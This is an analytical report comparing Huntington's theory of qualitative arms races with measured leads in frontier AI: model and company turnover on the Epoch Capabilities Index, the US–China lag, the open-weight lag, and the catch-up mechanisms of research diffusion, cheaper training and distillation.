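# Short-lived leads in frontier AI: model turnover, fast followers and whether advantages decay or compound

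## What did Huntington mean by a qualitative arms race?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and first place changes hands often. Companies and governments still spend heavily to get ahead. Scholars of military competition have long asked whether such spending can produce a lasting lead, first about warships and later about nuclear weapons. In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that when rivals compete by inventing new weapons, each invention restarts the contest and nobody stays ahead for long. His argument rests on several mechanisms, each of which can be checked against what has happened in AI.

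### Two kinds of race

Huntington defines an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states in peacetime, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each state sets its goal relative to the other's strength, such as parity or three ships to the rival's two. The race is quantitative if the states add more of the forces they already have, and qualitative if they replace those forces with new and more effective kinds. The French and German armies ran a mostly quantitative race between 1871 and 1914. They competed on the number of peacetime soldiers and reserves, and an increase on one side reliably brought a comparable increase on the other. The French and British navies ran a qualitative race in the 1850s and 1860s, when they replaced sail with steam and then wooden hulls with iron armour.

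Most arms races have both quantitative and qualitative elements. Huntington thinks that every race begins as a quantitative one, and that the two states keep roughly the same target ratio even after a new weapon has become the decisive one. He compares the quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length, in which the side with more resources and determination pulls ahead and a side that has fallen well behind almost never recovers. He compares the qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A new weapon opens a new race, first to develop it and then to accumulate it, and the result of the previous race stops mattering much. Huntington writes that superiority in quality, once achieved, is "always lost". Faster innovation makes each dash shorter and leaves less time for either side to build up a superiority in numbers.

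Huntington saw this as good news because he thought rivals who keep returning to rough equality have less reason to fight than they would if one were about to fall behind for good. He expected preventive war in the latter situation. He concluded that the qualitative race might be "a most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Why a qualitative lead gets lost

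A new weapon gives both sides a fresh start because it devalues the old stock, and the side with the larger stock loses more. Huntington's main example is the Dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship that Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed for the Royal Navy in 1904. It made every existing battleship obsolescent. Britain had 63 battleships of the older type to Germany's 26, or about 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve Dreadnoughts and Germany nine, or about 1.3 to 1. Many Germans welcomed Fisher's decision for this reason, while British critics thought it amounted to sinking a good part of their own fleet.

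Britain did not lose its lead, however. German strength in the new class peaked in 1911 at 64 per cent of the British figure, and by 1912 Britain's superiority was again beyond challenge. Huntington attributes this to the lack of a further innovation in time. If Germany had introduced a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909, he argues, Britain would have had to start over. So a single devaluation only narrows a lead, and keeping it narrow requires new devaluations to come faster than the leader can rebuild its numbers.

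Rivals also tend to innovate at nearly the same time. Before the First World War, this happened because private arms firms sold to any state that would buy, so the major powers drew on a common pool of knowledge and ended up with similar weapons. Governments later took over military research and made it secret, but Huntington thought the pattern survived because separate groups of scientists with equal ability and opportunity who work on the same problem are likely to reach the same answer at about the same time. His example is the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union exploded only ten months after the United States did. He thought recent experience gave almost no basis for the constant fear that a rival would make a decisive breakthrough.

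Even when one side develops a weapon first, it may be unable to use the advantage. In Huntington's day, a weapon took several years to go from original design to operation in quantity. In that time knowledge of it leaks, and the second power starts its own programme before the first has enough of the weapon to matter. He cites the *Merrimac*, the Confederate ironclad of the American Civil War, which was supreme for a single day. Followers can catch up through leaks or simultaneous discovery, and even perfect secrecy cannot stop a rival laboratory from finding the same answer independently.

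Innovation also tends to help the weaker side, at least for a while. A state that is behind in the existing weapon has little to lose when that weapon becomes obsolete, whereas the leader has good reason to be conservative. France, outnumbered at sea, laid down four ironclads in 1858 and two more in 1859, while the British Admiralty went on building wooden ships through 1860. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or building and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain had nineteen to France's thirteen, because British industry could outbuild French industry once the British government decided to try. Huntington therefore limits the claim, arguing that the long-run effect of an innovation depends on things other than who was ahead when it appeared.

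Huntington advises a superior power to introduce innovations itself if it can. Doing so removes much of the weaker side's advantage. The traditional British rule was never to introduce anything that would make existing ships obsolete, but to have an emergency building programme ready in case someone else did. Fisher reversed the rule because other navies were already moving towards the all-big-gun ship, and Huntington thinks he was right. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb seems to him a parallel case.

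Huntington's last mechanism is cost, which explains how a qualitative race can go on for decades. A quantitative race moves more and more of a nation's resources from civilian to military use, until people in one country or the other demand an end to it, by negotiation or by war. In a qualitative race, the money moves from old forces to new ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden ships, and from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, when Britain introduced the Dreadnought. Huntington says costs climb steeply only when a state tries to keep both the old forces and the new.

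The claim about military spending is probably the weakest part of the argument. It rests on a few budgets, and budgets can fall for other reasons. Huntington notes that British governments of the period wanted to economise. Later figures fit the claim only in part. *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974), a study for the National War College, found that American and Soviet defence spending each rose about threefold in real terms in the quarter-century after 1947, but that the burden relative to population and national income declined after the mid-1950s.

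### The atomic monopoly and later objections

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a long time for a lead that Huntington expected to vanish. He grants that the American advantage was marked and calls it rare. The United States had developed the bomb during the Second World War and carried it into a new rivalry with the Soviet Union. Once that rivalry was under way, he argues, the usual pattern set in, and the gap shrank from four years for the atomic bomb to ten months for the hydrogen bomb. The explanation is plausible, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend. It also implies that a lead can last for years if the rival was not yet competing in earnest when the leader began, a condition missing from the slogan about qualitative superiority.

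Jennings tested the thesis on American and Soviet data from 1945 to 1973. He counted a race as qualitative if new forms of weapon replaced old ones every five years on average. He found six revolutionary changes in strategic offensive systems in 28 years, or one every 4.7 years, which only just meets that standard. As the competition became more qualitative, the two powers moved towards rough nuclear parity and a steadier relationship, as Huntington had predicted. Jennings called this qualified support because other causes could also explain the steadier relationship, such as the Soviet Union's need to station forces on its Chinese border and both sides' fear of nuclear destruction. He also found that no race is purely qualitative or quantitative, since after each breakthrough the rivals compete to build more of the new weapon.

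His finding that is hardest to reconcile with Huntington's argument is that the United States kept its lead in quality throughout. The Soviet Union reached parity partly by building more. By 1970 it had passed the United States in total nuclear delivery systems, though it still lagged in their quality and in the number of warheads they carried. The Americans lost successive advantages but were usually ahead again with the next system. So "always lost" can be true of each lead but misleading about who leads over thirty years. Huntington's evidence supports equality of military power better than equality of technology.

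*Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) questions the drift towards equality itself, arguing that major innovations can dramatically shift the distribution of power between states. Had the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, succeeded, it might have devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal and left the United States dominant. The programme never reached that point, so the example shows only that such a shift is possible. But it reverses Huntington's first mechanism, since a new weapon can devalue the follower's stock as easily as the leader's.

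A further objection is that military technology may now be too hard to copy. Imperial Germany was able to build a battleship comparable to the Dreadnought, but China was struggling to match American jet fighters when Gilli and Gilli (2018) studied the question in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They attribute the difference to an exponential rise in the complexity of military technology, which has made copying so difficult that it no longer saves time or money. Huntington assumed that rivals had roughly equal ability. If complexity undermines that assumption, simultaneous innovation becomes much less likely, and leaked knowledge is less useful to whoever obtains it.

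### The vocabulary of AI competition

The AI models discussed in this report are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running large quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and it roughly indicates how much hardware and money went into a model.

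A trained model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so most developers of frontier models keep their weights secret. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

A model generation is a set of models that replaces an earlier set, usually because the developer has used more training compute, better methods or both. Developers often give a new generation a new version number, but there is no agreed rule for how big the improvement has to be. It was clear whether a battleship was a Dreadnought, but it is often a matter of judgement whether an AI release is a new kind of system or a better version of the old one. In those cases, it is also a matter of judgement whether the race is qualitative in Huntington's sense at that point.

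Measurement is harder too. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that observers of earlier races could count battleships, missiles or bombs, although they could not tell from the count whether a state could use its weapons effectively. The nearest equivalent in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs in a computer program, with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores bunch together near the maximum and no longer show who is ahead.

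Two developers' scores can be used to measure the distance between them in two ways. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on one date. The time lag is the number of months since the leader had the follower's current capability. If L(t) is the leader's score at time t and F(t) the follower's, the gap is L(t) − F(t), and the lag is the value of τ for which L(t − τ) = F(t). Huntington uses both kinds of measure without naming them. He describes a lag when he cites the ten months between the hydrogen bombs, and a gap when he cites the figure of 64 per cent of British Dreadnought strength.

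The follower's lag in time and its gap in points can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the leader gains 12 points a year and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is 6 points. If the leader's pace then settles at 24 points a year and the follower cuts its lag to four months, the gap becomes 8 points, and the lead has grown in points although it has shrunk in time.

The size of a gap depends on the scale of the test, so a difference of 5 points may be trivial on one benchmark and large on another. A lag does not depend on the scale, since it only requires matching the follower's score to a date in the leader's past, but it does depend on which dates one uses. If the leader has had a better model in its laboratory for months before release, a lag calculated from release dates will not show it.

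Huntington wrote about arms races between pairs of states. He thought the idea of a general arms race among many powers was a mistake, because such a race is only the sum of several two-state rivalries. Frontier models, however, come mostly from companies, which compete for customers and investors as well as for any strategic purpose. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

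The commercial side of AI partly resembles the arms trade before 1914, when private firms sold the same technology to every buyer. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compared AI to the steel and chemical industries of the late nineteenth century. It predicted that if commerce drove AI and military uses stayed close to civilian ones, the technology would reach armed forces around the world faster, and first movers would find it harder to keep their advantage, at least in narrow applications. Turnover among companies is poor evidence for this prediction about countries, because the United States' lead over China does not change when one American company takes first place from another.

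## How long do leads in frontier AI last?

How long a lead in frontier AI has lasted has depended greatly on whether it belonged to a single model, a company, a country, or closed models as a group over open-weight ones. Since early 2024, the typical top model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, while American companies have held first place on the most widely used index since 2023. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, depending on who measures the gap and how.

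Many of these figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

### How the index works

No single benchmark can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, because it would be too hard for the older ones or too easy for the newer ones. Epoch AI compares them using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

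As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning programming tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

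Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores have a rough meaning. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

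Every score apart from the two anchors has a margin of error, usually two or three points either way for recent models. Old scores also shift a little whenever Epoch adds new results and repeats the calculation. Both affect judgments about who led and when.

### Seven weeks for a model, longer for a company

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, citing Epoch's count, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

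GPT-4 led for so long partly because it started so far ahead. It scores about 126, while its best rival four months later, Anthropic's Claude 2, scores under 120. The frontier was also moving more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so a lead of a given size now disappears in roughly half the time.

The seven-week figure counts changes of model, so it understates how long companies have held the lead. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in 2026 show that OpenAI replaced one of its own models in eight of the 17 changes, as when GPT-5 took over from o3-pro. Counting only changes of company leaves nine, with a median stay in first place of about eleven weeks. OpenAI held first place for about 80 per cent of the time between the end of February 2024 and early June 2026. Three of its four spells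 lasted around six or seven months, while Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days. Jennings found a similar pattern in American weapons during the Cold War.

The turnover has continued. Globaia, whose dashboard uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories since GPT-4. It puts the best score at 174, up from 162 after the last of the 17 changes, in June 2026.

Several of the changes in leader are too small to mean much on their own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 0.8 of a point, which is under three weeks of progress at the recent pace and well inside the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by 0.3 of a point. Whether a change happened can also depend on the edition of the index. In a table Epoch AI published with data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was still two points ahead of the newly released GPT-5.2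 Pro. In the 2026 table, GPT-5.2 Pro is two points ahead, so its release counts as a change of leader.

So the figures of 17 changes and seven weeks are approximate, but they show that the leading companies are close together, at least in the models they release.

### From scores to months

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 reached scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. The time between the two releases, for example, gives a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

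The lag between two companies is hard to measure precisely because capabilities rise in jumps, when new models are released. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, score 135.8 and 136.6, and its full o1 model, released on 17 December, scores 142.7. DeepSeek took 4.3 months to match the September models, but o1, the first American model to score at least as high as R1, had come out only 34 days before R1. No American model scored exactly 139.7, so the lag was somewhere between one month and four, and careful analysts can publish estimates that differ by months depending on which model they measure from.

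### The American lead over China

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the ECI has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI calculated these figures from data ending in December 2025, but its later scores can be used to continue the series. The table below lists each American model that set a new record between September 2024 and February 2026, along with the first Chinese model that scored at least as high.

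| American model | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (Sep 2024) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.7 | 4.3 |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | 144.8 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | 144.8 | 3.8 |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 148.2 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro (Jun 2025) | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 148.2 | 7.6 |
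| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (Apr 2026) | 150.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (Oct 2025) | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 (Apr 2026) | 150.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 153.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Dec 2025) | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | 157.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026) | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | 157.3 | 5.3 |

The average lag is six and a half months. It was longest for o3, OpenAI's model of April 2025, and somewhat shorter for the models of the following winter, but it has not fallen steadily towards zero. The table also leaves out gaps that were still open. By early August 2026 no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then five months old.

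Individual rows are somewhat uncertain, since many of the matches are by less than a point. For example, on the 2026 scores no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until September 2024, 18 months after its release, which is longer than the 14-month maximum that Epoch had published. But DeepSeek had released a model 14 months after GPT-4 that fell short by less than two points, within the margin of error.

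China's lag has shortened since the GPT-4 period, but the gap in capability may not have narrowed much. A 14-month lag equalled about 9 points at the old pace of 8 points a year, as does a 7-month lag at the newer pace of 15. Much of the apparent catching up could simply reflect faster progress at the frontier.

Estimates from late 2026 mostly agree with the table. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites the same figure from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, but the institute also used the ECI, so this adds little independent evidence. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the lag could reach nine months. The lowest estimate is from Zhang Yaqin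 of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). On the ECI, the lag is that short only for R1, and only under the more generous convention, which gives three to six months for the later Chinese models in the table.

### Closed models and open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open models behind closed ones overlaps heavily with the lag of China behind the United States. The open-model lag still matters separately because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it.

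In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged state-of-the-art closed models by about three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a lag of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Those two averages are hard to reconcile. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI reports a frontier trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Jumps between releases and the choice of convention may explain some of the discrepancy. Four months is probably the low end of the plausible range.

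A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks supports that reading. The analysts measured the lag on each benchmark separately instead of combining them into an index. They set thresholds on every benchmark, usually at intervals of 5 percentage points, and counted the months from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model first did. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are one such measurement. If the same closed and open-weight models were the first across several thresholds on a benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once, which left about 110 measurements.

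Nine of the benchmarks are public, so developers can see the questions, and eight are private. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

The most likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on them, and that developers of open-weight models do more of this. Epoch AI likewise notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so its own index could understate the gap. The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because the big closed developers have more customers and more varied data, but call this speculation.

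The analysts date each gap by the month in which it closed, so one that opened in September 2024 and closed in January 2025 counts as a measurement for January. If they used the opening month, the most recent months would contain only gaps that open models had closed quickly, because the slow ones would still be open, and the lag would seem to shrink even if nothing had changed. The drawback of using the closing month is that a new open model sometimes closes a very old gap. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced a ten-month measurement on one benchmark although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier. The method measures how long gaps had lasted by the time they closed, which is related to a model's current distance from the frontier but not the same.

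There are several other weaknesses, and most of them would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long:

- Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.
- Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed developers' systems. Either could have helped closed models cross thresholds early.
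- Benchmark organisers usually test more closed models than open ones. The first model past a threshold tends to have had some luck, and the group with more attempts gets more of it.
- Many scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves.
- Not every benchmark covers every important model. The analysts dropped a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the result. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to keep a measurement that it had rejected.

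Eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too high. The finding that the lag has grown since January 2025 is better supported than either estimate of its length, because it appears in two sets of benchmarks that don't overlap. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models makes little difference from July 2024 onwards, but gives a notably longer lag before then.

### Cyber capabilities

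Government testers have paid particular attention to how far open models lag in hacking, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes available without safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own tests, reported a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

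The lower and upper figures come from different kinds of test. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also built simulated company networks for the models to attack. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

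This narrowing seems to conflict with the growing lag on the 17 benchmarks. The two results cover different skills, and AISI's more recent figure rests on two open models, so both could be right. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

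By October 2026, Epoch AI had estimated a longer lag. Its *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of the ECI for cyber tasks. The April jumps may account for the increase, but AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the two figures do not establish a trend. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on an unrelated skill, reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

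### How a gap of 3 per cent can be a lag of six months

Also in October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, estimated that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals. China Daily reported that this was the smallest gap on record, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The gap was 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These numbers appear to conflict with a lag of half a year.

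But the percentage is a capability gap and the half-year is a time lag. The ECI gives both for the same pair of models. In July 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 157.3 and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Kimi K3 was therefore 3.2 per cent behind in score and between four and five and a half months behind in time, depending on how the lag is measured.

The 3.2 per cent figure is meaningless because it depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch had set its two anchor models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the scores would be 57.3 and 62.5 and the same gap would be 8 per cent, but the lag in months would not change.

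The same problem affects a much-quoted figure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March and described it as "effectively closed". Heffernan gives the underlying ratings, which come from Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464 gives 2.7 per cent, but nothing about these ratings makes 1,464 a sensible divisor. By the usual formula for ratings of this type, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage and a fair measure of what voters can notice in a single answer, but it doesn't show how long ago American models were at the Chinese level.

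Whether the American lead has been unbroken depends on the measure. Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, but no Chinese model has ever led on the ECI.

Percentages make more sense on a test with a real zero, such as the share of problems solved, but the gap on such a test shrinks as all models get better at it. On ARC-AGI, for example, with its difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, two models with ECI scores of 143 and 148 should get 38 and 63 per cent of the puzzles right. Two later models, at 157 and 162, should get 92 and 97 per cent. The gap in puzzles solved falls from 25 percentage points to 5, although the follower is just as far behind in capability.

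ECI points avoid that problem, but the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an interval on the ECI depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, much as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A lag in months avoids this objection, but four months of rapid progress can bring a larger gain in capability than nine months of slow progress.

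Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, while people have constantly described China as catching up. A percentage gap that falls from 15 to 3 within a year easily gives that impression, even if the lag has stayed at around six months.

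## How do followers catch up so quickly?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models reach American levels after about half a year, partly by using things the leaders have already discovered or built. Epoch AI adds that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because one that both can use equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

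### Published research and moving researchers

The easiest thing for a follower to learn from a leader is that something is possible. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reports that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, and probably used about half as much compute. Reasoning models spread in much the same way, and several laboratories had their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

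SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes a repeating cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. It finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation halves with each generation. This is compatible with the growing lag on private benchmarks, because the leader may have released better models by the time a follower matches its first one.

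Imitation still takes time. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and it usually has to experiment first. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not saved them much experimentation.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, as some did when they left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI. But the leaders can usually pay more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Movement between companies probably helps keep the American leaders close to one another, but it is a less convincing explanation of how China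 keeps up.

### Falling training costs

The compute needed for a given level of performance falls every year as developers improve their methods and data. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that it falls by a factor of about 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the statistical approach behind the ECI, gives a factor of about 6. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives a factor of 16 to 60.

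The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so their figure reflects improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires general abilities from a huge body of text. The higher estimates use newer models and benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular kinds of task. Scher also looks at the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. That measures how little compute somebody needs to reproduce an existing capability, and some of these models will have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, whose own compute is not counted.

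The time a follower needs to catch up depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a particular model, and its compute does not grow. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of 3 a year, the follower can match it after 25 months. A factor of 6 gives 15 months, a factor of 16 gives 10 months, and a factor of 60 gives just under 7 months. Only the last is close to the lag that Chinese models have had. Growing compute would shorten all of these times, but the lower estimates would still not fully explain the short lag. Copying is supposed to explain the rest, but the highest estimate may already include its effect.

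Cheaper training helps followers reach levels of capability that the leaders reached earlier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier with a lag of a year or less. But leaders benefit from better methods too, and some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Lower costs can therefore shorten a follower's lag without enabling it to overtake the leader.

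### Open-weight models as a starting point

When a company releases a model's weights, other companies can build on its expensive pretraining and spend their own money on post-training. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a blog post, relays an account of Chinese progress in which DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and other laboratories close the rest of the gap through post-training. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible. If the account is right, several Chinese companies' progress depends heavily on DeepSeek.

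DeepSeek has published methods as well as weights, including one method that reduces the memory a model needs when it runs and another that makes a form of training cheaper. American companies can read about these methods too, so openness also helps the leaders. It probably helps followers more, because a company that already has a better base model has less use for DeepSeek's.

Open releases can also pass on what a developer has learned from a closed model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from American models and the rest acquire them through open weights and published designs. A company could therefore benefit from Claude or GPT without querying either model.

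### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The teacher might, for example, give 70 per cent to "therefore", 25 per cent to "so" and 5 per cent to "but".

If the developer can see these probabilities, it can train the student to reproduce them. Call the teacher's probability for token v p(v) and the student's q(v). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

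−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. One position in the text therefore teaches the student that "therefore" is likely, that "so" is a reasonable alternative and that "but" is a poor one.

Companies that sell access to closed models normally provide text without the full set of probabilities. If the teacher writes "therefore", the student's developer can only reduce −log q("therefore"), and that example contains no information about "so". Over many samples the teacher will write "so" a quarter of the time, and the text-based loss will average out to the sum above, but sampling adds noise, so training takes more data. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally referred only to training on probabilities. Current arguments about Chinese developers mostly concern training on text.

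The most useful training text often includes the steps that lead to an answer. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One answer from an expensive model can be reused in many training runs, which is part of the attraction for a developer short of compute.

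A stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This requires many tasks and a reliable way to grade the attempts, and the stronger model can provide both. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's answers. Because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, the student may surpass its teacher on some tasks. But its developer has to run the reinforcement learning itself, which takes compute.

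### The allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the three companies got access through intermediaries. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), except those in the last column, which assume 10,000 tokens per exchange.

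| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main targets, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning in multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
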